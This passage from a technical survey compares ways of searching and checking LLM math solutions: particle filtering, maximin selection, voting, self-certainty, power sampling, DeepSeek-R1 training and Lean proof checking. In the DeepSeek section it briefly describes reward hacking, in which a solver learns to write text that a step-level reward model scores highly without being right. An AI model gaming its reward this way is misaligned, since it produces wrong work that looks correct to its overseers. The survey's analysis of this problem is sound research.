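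Suppose one of 64 prefixes wrongly scores 1.0 and the rest score 0.5. A beam search that keeps 16 prefixes and extends each four times could fill up with descendants of the overrated prefix within two steps. A particle filter makes fewer than two copies of the overrated prefix on average at the first draw. But if the PRM keeps overrating its descendants by the same amount, those descendants make up about 70% of the population after ten draws, unless chance removes them early. Particle filtering therefore protects well against a single wrong score but less well against a mistake the PRM repeats.

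Puri and colleagues compared it with DVTS and best-of-N on MATH-500, with a budget of 64 solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B:

| Solver | Best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

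The gains over best-of-64 are 13 to 16 points for the Llama solvers and 3 to 4 for the Qwen solvers. Puri and colleagues left out majority voting and beam search. They left out beam search because Hugging Face had reported that DVTS beats it at budgets above 16, but that result did not hold in the DORA comparison.

Giannone and colleagues did test beam search, with the same PRM and two general Qwen2.5 solvers. On samples of 128 problems from four benchmarks, particle filtering won four comparisons with beam search, tied one and lost three. The table gives their AIME results, averaged over five runs and over budgets of 2 to 32:

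| | Best-of-N | Beam search | Particle filtering | With annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 1.5B solver | 7.2% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 11.2% |
| AIME 2024, 7B solver | 20.2% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| AIME 2025, 1.5B solver | 3.6% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| AIME 2025, 7B solver | 15.8% | 16.2% | 19.8% | 25.1% |

Particle filtering averages about two points more than beam search here, less than one AIME problem.

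The last column adds a correction for early collapse, in which a few prefixes take nearly all the draws. The correction divides the scores by a temperature of

$$\frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

at step $t$ of at most $T$, where ESS is the effective sample size. If one of four prefixes has a 97% chance and the others have 1% each, the temperature near the start is about 3.8, and the leader's chance falls to 53%. The correction applies only in the first half of the search, and only when the effective size is at most half of $N$.

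The published formulas leave the scale of the scores unclear. If the exponent uses scores between 0 and 1, one prefix can be at most 2.7 times as likely as another, and the effective size can't fall below 79% of $N$, so the correction would never start. The experiments probably used a steeper scale, such as log-odds, on which a score of 0.99 gets 99 times the weight of a score of 0.5. The scale is worth checking when implementing particle filtering, because it determines how much one overconfident score can dominate the draw.

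Giannone and colleagues also tried looking one step ahead. The solver writes a trial step from each prefix, and the search multiplies the prefix's weight by the PRM's score for that step, then discards the step. For Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, this raised average accuracy from 20.8% to 23.0%, but the solver has to write an extra step per prefix at each draw that uses lookahead. They acknowledge that annealing helps less as the number of particles grows, and that it can't correct a PRM whose scores are consistently wrong.

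### Penalising prefixes that resemble one another

Maximin selection, the method that Joo and Klabjan built on their analysis of noisy scores, chooses the surviving prefixes as a group. From all the candidates, it looks for the set $Q$ of $m$ prefixes that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in Q}s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in Q}k_{ij}}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the PRM's score for prefix $i$, and $k_{ij}$ is the similarity of prefixes $i$ and $j$, which is 1 for identical prefixes and near 0 for unrelated ones. $B$ sets the size of the penalty, and when $B = 0$ the method is ordinary beam search.

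The penalty is based on the idea that a PRM tends to misjudge similar prefixes in the same way. A PRM turns each prefix into a vector of numbers and computes the score from that vector, so prefixes with nearly the same vector get nearly the same score. A feature that leads the PRM to overrate one probably leads it to overrate the other. In the car problem, both A and B assume the two legs take equal time, so a PRM that misses this mistake in A will probably miss it in B.

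Joo and Klabjan assume that the PRM's error varies smoothly with the vector, within a limit set by $B$. They prove that the penalty is then the largest possible total error over the kept set. The penalty is $16B$ for 16 identical prefixes, because all their errors add up, and $4B$ for 16 unrelated ones. "Maximin" means choosing the set with the highest total score in this worst case.

Suppose the search must keep two of the four first steps, A and B have a similarity of 0.9, every other pair has a similarity of 0.1, and $B$ is 0.3. The penalty is $0.3\sqrt{2+2k}$ for a pair with similarity $k$:

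| Kept pair | Total score | Penalty | Total minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.45 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| A and D | 1.35 | 0.44 | **0.91** |
| B and D | 1.20 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| A and C | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| C and D | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Maximin keeps A and D, so the correct solution survives, but only by a small margin. If D had scored 0.50 instead of 0.55, or if $B$ had been below about 0.21, the search would have kept A and B. When the two best prefixes are different wordings of the same sound idea, the penalty may also replace one of them with a worse alternative.

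The right size for $B$ depends on the PRM's true errors, which a user can't observe on a new problem. Joo and Klabjan estimate $B$ from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution. On 100 MATH problems, this gave 79% accuracy, while fixed values of $B$ from 0.03 to 1 gave between 71% and 78%. Measuring similarity by the ordinary distance between vectors, instead of the angle between them, lowered accuracy to 74%.

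There are about $4.9 \times 10^{14}$ ways to keep 16 prefixes out of 64, too many to check, so the algorithm builds a good set one prefix at a time. It then swaps kept prefixes for dropped ones as long as doing so improves the objective. With 16 candidates, this adds only about 0.3% to the running time, because the PRM has already computed the vectors.

### How maximin compares with best-of-N

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin with the same verifier and two small solvers as in their comparison of beam search with best-of-N. The table gives the results for $N = 64$:

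| Solver and benchmark | Best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GSM8K | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, AIME 2024 | 5.6% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
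| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

Across these eight comparisons and the eight at $N = 16$, maximin beat beam search 13 times, tied twice and lost once, with an average gain of 2.1 points. Against best-of-N, it won 11 times and tied five times, with an average gain of 1.4 points. All four AIME comparisons with the Qwen solver were ties. The clearest gain was on MATH-500 with Phi, where maximin solved 19 more of the 500 problems than beam search and 22 more than best-of-N.

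The paper's main claim is an average improvement of 17–35% over beam search. This figure is relative and depends heavily on the AIME sets, which have 30 problems each. With Phi on AIME 2024 at $N = 16$, a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as an improvement of about 100%, but it amounts to little more than one problem. Averaging the relative gains in the published table for each solver and budget gives 28%, 3%, 26% and 9%, which doesn't match the claimed range. The text also describes a rise from 6.7% to 13.3% for Phi on AIME 2024 at $N = 64$, but the table gives 7.8% and 8.9%.

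When Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the PRM's scores, maximin lost less accuracy than beam search, which fell from 71% to 59% at the highest noise level. They state that maximin started at 79%, but its percentage changes fit a starting accuracy of 74%. If it started at 74%, it fell to 73% with noise of standard deviation 1 and to 70% with standard deviation 3. Larger swings in the scores raise the estimate of $B$, so maximin probably relied more on variety as the noise grew.

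This test supports maximin's robustness to independent noise, but the penalty is meant for errors shared by similar prefixes. A more direct test would measure how often the kept set contains a viable prefix when the PRM overrates a whole group of similar candidates. Joo and Klabjan also did not compare maximin with REBASE, DORA or particle filtering, so the penalty may add little to the gains from dividing the search budget more evenly.

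## Solving problems without a learned verifier

Spreading a search over more candidates limits the damage from a wrong score, but it still requires a PRM to score them. Other methods work without a PRM and judge an answer by how often the solver reaches it, by the probabilities the solver assigned to its own words, or with a program that checks proofs exactly.

### When the solver's commonest answer is wrong

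Majority voting works because right solutions reach the same answer, while slips and misreadings usually lead to different wrong ones. If a model produces the right answer more often than any single wrong answer, a vote over enough samples will almost always select it, even if fewer than half the samples are right.

Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a solver reaches 40 km/h, the right answer to the car problem, in 30% of its solutions. It reaches 45 km/h in either 20% or 45% of them, and its remaining answers all differ from one another. The table gives the chance that voting picks the right answer, with ties broken at random.

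| Solutions | 45 km/h in 20% of solutions | 45 km/h in 45% of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 16 | 72% | 24% |
| 64 | 87% | 8% |
| 256 | 99% | under 1% |

In the second case, the 64 solutions almost certainly include the right answer, but the vote selects a wrong one 92% of the time. Drawing more samples only makes the vote more likely to return the solver's most common answer. The winning answer has about 30% of the votes when it is right and about 45% when it is wrong, so a user who put more trust in answers with a larger share of the votes would trust the wrong answers more.

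*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how often majority votes fail, using three open reasoning models and 150 problems from contests held in 2025 and 2026. A vote among 16 solutions was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval: 32% to 56%). Even a perfect PRM would have gained only 9.3 percentage points over voting by ranking the finished solutions, because it could not fix the errors where none of the 16 had the right answer.

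Ma and Zhang also tried to correct the vote with eight further attempts, changing the answer only when enough of them agreed on a different one. Further reasoning by the same solver changed very few answers, and none when seven of the eight attempts had to agree. Having the solver write eight programs worked better. When at least six programs returned the same new answer, the change corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct ones wrong. A more accurate model corrected up to nine per 100, but no combination of two models clearly beat the more accurate one alone, even when that model voted over only eight solutions.

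So when one solver's answers repeatedly agree, that is only weak evidence against a systematic mistake. Writing a program helps because the computer does the arithmetic, but the program can still compute the wrong quantity. In the car problem, a program that averages 30 and 60 returns 45 every time.

### Choosing by the solver's own confidence

A solver assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities may show which of its solutions are sound. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define the self-certainty of a solution with $n$ tokens as

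$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,p_{ij}\right),$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. This measures how far the solver's predictions are from giving every token the same chance. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The measure costs almost nothing, since the solver computes the probabilities anyway.

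A simpler measure, the average log-probability of the tokens the solver actually wrote, turned out to favour solutions that never reach an answer, often because they repeat themselves. Self-certainty gave those solutions low scores. Kang and colleagues compared several ways of using it on the MATH test set, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writing 64 solutions to each problem:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
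| First solution that has an answer | 49.1% |
| Solution with the highest self-certainty | 56.7% |
| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 32.9% |
| Majority voting | 63.4% |
| Voting weighted by self-certainty rank | 64.1% |

Picking the most certain solution works better than taking the first one but is nearly seven points worse than voting. Averaging certainty by answer does worst, probably because one overconfident solution can make a rare answer win.

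The weighted vote gives the solution ranked $r$th out of $N$ a weight of $(N-r+1)^p$. If the only right solution among the four to the car problem ranks first, and the two that give 45 km/h rank second and third, then at $p=1$ the right answer gets 4 votes and the wrong one gets $3+2=5$. At $p=2$, the right answer wins by 16 to 13. But a large $p$ helps only if confidence predicts correctness well, and when Kang and colleagues raised $p$ from 1.2 to 2, accuracy fell to 60.0%. They found the best $p$ on the test problems themselves, so the 0.7-point gain over plain voting may be slightly too high.

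Another approach is to ask. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, add the question "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)" after a solution and take the probability of "Yes" as its confidence, $c_i$. These raw confidences are unreliable, so they train the solver to predict a better target, which they call soft self-consistency:

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

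This is the share of the total confidence held by solutions that give answer $y$. Computing it requires no known answers, but it repeats the vote's mistakes. If the confidences in the car problem's solutions A to D are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, this method trains the solver toward 63% confidence in 45 km/h and 25% confidence in 40 km/h.

Huang and colleagues compared this confidence with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, rating each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after self-calibration, generated 16 solutions per question. Of the three test sets, only MathQA, which contains math word problems, is close to the PRM's subject. The other two test object counting and school science.

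| Method | MathQA | Object counting | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 with the PRM | 87.5% | 76.6% | 89.6% |
| Best-of-16 with the solver's confidence | 86.8% | 76.4% | 89.8% |
| Majority voting | 86.3% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Voting weighted by confidence | 87.8% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

The confidence takes about ten extra tokens per solution to compute and does nearly as well as a separate 7-billion-parameter model. But plain voting beats both on two of the three problem sets, all of which are fairly easy.

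Confidence becomes less useful on hard problems. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, looked at programming tasks that the open model GPT-OSS-120B solves less than 20% of the time. Its wrong solutions had slightly higher average confidence than its right ones, 9.03 against 8.79. Kong and colleagues argue that a solver that is certain from the outset has often committed itself to the first approach it found. They therefore reward solutions that start hesitantly and end confidently:

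$$S = C_{\text{final}} - \alpha\,C_{\text{initial}}.$$

Both terms are averages of token confidence, one over the last part of the reasoning and one over the first. A token's confidence is the average negative log-probability of the five likeliest candidates, which is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability. The windows cover either 20% of the text or 2,048 tokens, after a short opening that the method skips. Because $\alpha$ is 3, the early part has three times the weight of the late part. A solution that starts at 9.0 and ends at 10.0 scores −17, while one that starts at 8.5 and ends at 9.5 scores −16 and ranks higher, although its confidence is lower in both windows.

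On the 30 problems of a 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver and 64 solutions each, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution | 76.5% |
| Highest self-certainty | 68.0% |
| Highest consilience score, best of four versions | 80.7% |
| Majority voting | 92.7% |

Selecting solutions by self-certainty did worse than picking one at random. Selecting by consilience did not, but voting scored 12 points higher than consilience. Weighting the vote by consilience added at most 0.6 points here, and weighting it by self-certainty added the same amount. On the AIME, with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen solver, the best of four weightings reached 82.7%, compared with 76.0% for a plain vote, a gain of two problems out of 30.

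The evidence that correct solutions begin with lower confidence comes mostly from programming. Only seven of the tournament problems that GPT-OSS-20B rarely solves could be used to test how confidence rises within a solution, and the result was not significant. Kong and colleagues designed the method chiefly for tasks where voting is impossible because correct answers rarely match word for word, whereas votes can be counted when a mathematical problem has a numerical answer.

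### Confidence on unfamiliar problems

A solver's confidence has an advantage over a PRM because it comes from the solver in use, so there is no mismatch with the solver that made the training labels. This advantage does not necessarily make confidence more reliable than a PRM on unfamiliar problems.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied what reinforcement learning does to confidence. Ordinary training gives a solver a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution. They have the solver state a confidence $q$ as well, and set the reward to

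$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The solver therefore gains both by stating its true chance of success and by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics and tested on mathematics and on five sets of questions from other subjects. A separate model of the same size was trained as an outcome verifier to judge the answers of the ordinarily trained solver. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last two columns give the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

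| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects | Right above wrong, mathematics | Right above wrong, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, ordinary training | 0.26 | 0.49 | 47% | 52% |
| Solver, calibrated training | 0.10 | 0.25 | 67% | 60% |
| Separate verifier | 0.10 | 0.33 | 78% | 55% |

The ordinarily trained solver answered 73% of mathematics problems correctly and 53% of problems in the other subjects. Its calibration errors were about as large as if its confidence had been near 100% on every answer, and even on mathematics its confidence was useless for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

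Calibrated training helped a great deal, but the error still more than doubled on unfamiliar subjects. The separate verifier ranked answers to mathematics problems better than the solver's own confidence did, but it lost nearly all of that ability on other subjects, while the solver's confidence lost less. Another version of the solver first learned to imitate written analyses of uncertainty. Its confidence matched the verifier on mathematics and ranked 66% of pairs correctly on other subjects, but the solver's accuracy in answering questions on those subjects dropped to 44%.

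This evidence suggests that trained confidence generalizes to new subjects somewhat better than a trained verifier does, though neither generalizes well. The test doesn't establish whether this holds for PRMs, because the verifier judged whole answers and the unfamiliar questions were about general knowledge and science. Finding out whether it holds for harder mathematics would require the same comparison on olympiad problems. A solver can also be confident in its own misconceptions. If it has learned to average the two speeds in the car problem, it will assign high probability to every token of that mistaken solution.

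### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Confidence can also shape solutions as the solver writes them. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) build on the observation that solutions a model considers likelier are more often right. They sample complete solutions in proportion to $p(x)^{\alpha}$, where $p(x)$ is the solver's original probability of writing solution $x$ and $\alpha$ is usually 4. With $\alpha=4$, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

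Lowering the temperature is similar but not equivalent, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately, without regard to what follows. Suppose opening X leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and opening Y leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each.

| Sampling method | Chance of opening X |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% |
| Low temperature ($1/4$) | 16% |
| Power distribution ($\alpha=4$) | 84% |

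Low temperature favours Y because the probabilities of its three solutions add up to 0.6. The power distribution favours X because X leads to the most likely single solution. Favouring X helps when Y is a common opening whose solutions don't agree on an answer. But if all three solutions from Y reach the same correct answer by different routes, majority voting finds that answer, while power sampling mostly discards it.

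Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, since that would mean adding up every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by rewriting:

1. The solver writes the next block of 192 tokens.
2. The procedure picks a random position in the text so far, and the solver rewrites everything after it.
3. The procedure compares the likelihoods of the two versions and decides at random whether to keep the new one, with better odds for a likelier version.
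4. After ten such rewrites, the solver moves on to the next block.

If the solver makes its rewrites by ordinary sampling, the chance of accepting one is

$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{p(\text{new})}{p(\text{old})}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\}.$$

At $\alpha=4$, a rewrite half as likely as the old version replaces it 12.5% of the time. Karan and Du generate the rewrites at low temperature, which requires a further correction. For solutions of $T$ tokens, with $M$ rewrites per block and blocks of $B$ tokens, the solver generates about $MT/(4B)$ times as much text as usual. In their experiments, where solutions average 679 tokens, this ratio is 8.84.

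Karan and Du's method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 49.6% with ordinary sampling to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% the same model reached after reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0% with no extra computation. It is unclear whether the remaining gain of about six points justifies generating nearly nine times as much text, which would also be enough for a vote among eight or nine solutions. Karan and Du compared only methods that return a single sample, so they did not test such a vote.

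Later tests are less favourable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found gains of 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH-500 for three base models, over a baseline that already used a fairly low temperature, but no consistent gain on the AIME. Across the AIME tests, the share of solutions without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The solver assigns high probability to both kinds of text, which is the weakness that Kang and colleagues found in average log-probability.

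*Power-SMC* (2026) uses a particle filter guided by the solver's own likelihoods instead of the PRM scores used in other particle filters. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than rewriting, with similar accuracy. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary best-of-N often matched or beat power sampling, and that sharpening helps only when the model already suits the task. Sharpened samples may also work poorly for voting because they resemble one another. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that low diversity can limit best-of-N and that repeated samples may settle on a stable but wrong consensus.

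### Branching where the solver is uncertain

Most tokens in a solution are almost determined by the text before them, so rewriting from one of them wastes computation. The entropy of the solver's next-token prediction is high where several continuations were plausible. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) skip the predictable blocks, rewrite near points of high entropy and try several alternatives there in *Sample Where You Struggle*. A tree search could use the same rule to decide where to branch, instead of branching at every line break.

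Experiments by Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that a few choices matter a great deal. They ran a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, alongside a version trained by reinforcement learning. They inserted a token at the 4% of positions where the two models' first choices differed, and the base model wrote everything else. The table gives accuracy per attempt on 120 AIME problems.

| Solver | Accuracy |
|---|---|
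| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement | 14.7% |
| The same, with the trained model's first choice there | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Taking one token in 25 from the trained model recovered about nine tenths of the benefit of training, but taking the base model's most likely token at the same points recovered much less. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also restricted power sampling to positions where a learned detector predicted a large difference between the two models, and accuracy stayed at 9.8%. So it may be fairly easy to find where the important decisions are, but the base model's probabilities are a poor guide to what to choose there. A PRM is meant to supply that judgement, while reinforcement learning supplies it by changing the solver.

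### Training the solver to check itself

The most influential decision against PRMs came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published its reasoning model and training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The first version, R1-Zero, learned from problems whose answers a program could check. It wrote 16 solutions to each problem. No model scored the individual steps, and each solution earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format.

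The training compares each solution with the others in its group. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_{16}$, solution $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes solutions with a positive advantage likelier. Leaving the format reward aside, if four of the 16 are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from that problem.

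Every step in a solution gets the same advantage, including any false start that the solver later corrected. In the chain where the solver first gives 45 km/h and then notices that the slow leg takes longer, a strict step checker would penalise the first line, whereas this training rewards the whole chain. During training, R1-Zero began to write longer solutions in which it rechecked its work and tried alternatives, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

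DeepSeek's first report also described two approaches that had failed. It gave these reasons for dropping PRMs:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too slow to collect at scale.
- A learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the solver learns to write text that scores well without being right. Retraining the PRM to keep up costs more computation and complicates the training.

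DeepSeek's tree search failed for related reasons. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and when DeepSeek limited how many the search could extend, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value model to judge unfinished text, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one well enough for the solver to keep improving.

These reasons apply differently when a PRM is used only to guide a search. Reward hacking in this sense happens when training repeatedly changes the solver to raise its PRM score. A search doesn't change the solver, although picking the highest-scoring of many candidates exploits the PRM's errors in a similar way. The report acknowledged that a PRM can help rank finished answers or guide a search, but said the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. It gave no measurements of either failed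 attempt. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, notes that the report places both attempts early in development without saying whether they came before or after R1-Zero.

Self-checking also has limits. Voting over several R1-Zero solutions raised its AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%, so single attempts still contained many errors that the model avoided in others. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training can also reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly. Training requires many problems with checkable answers, although the solver needs no checker afterward.

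### Letting a proof checker decide

In formal mathematics, the solver writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every inference. The checker rejects an invalid step at once. After a valid step, it lists what remains to be proved, and it accepts the proof only when nothing remains.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, searches for proofs in this way. A neural network proposes the next steps and estimates how promising each unfinished proof is. That estimate is a learned score with the same weaknesses as a PRM's. For example, the network may give a high score to a valid step that leads to an unprovable goal. A bad estimate can waste search time or prevent the search from finding a proof, but it can't make the search return a false proof unless the checker itself has a bug.

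Extra attempts are more useful when a formal system checks the proofs. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. The checker identifies the valid proof without any ranking, so accuracy equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt succeeds. A learned verifier could wrongly accept any of the roughly 495 invalid attempts. However, a search that uses a formal checker can still discard every viable partial proof, so there is as much reason to keep several candidates as in any other search.

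At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some of its proofs took up to three days to find. Later systems automate more of the work. Harmonic's Aristotle combines formal search with a language model that drafts informal arguments and turns them into lemmas, and it reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems.

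A proof checker can't tell whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and this matters even for the car problem. A correct formal version says that for every positive distance $d$,

$$\frac{2d}{\frac{d}{30}+\frac{d}{60}} = 40,$$

and Lean can verify it. Lean would just as readily verify that $(30+60)/2 = 45$, which is true but answers a different question. Most problems reach a solver in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them before a checker can help. If a language model does the translating, its errors are as hard to detect as those of any other unchecked step.
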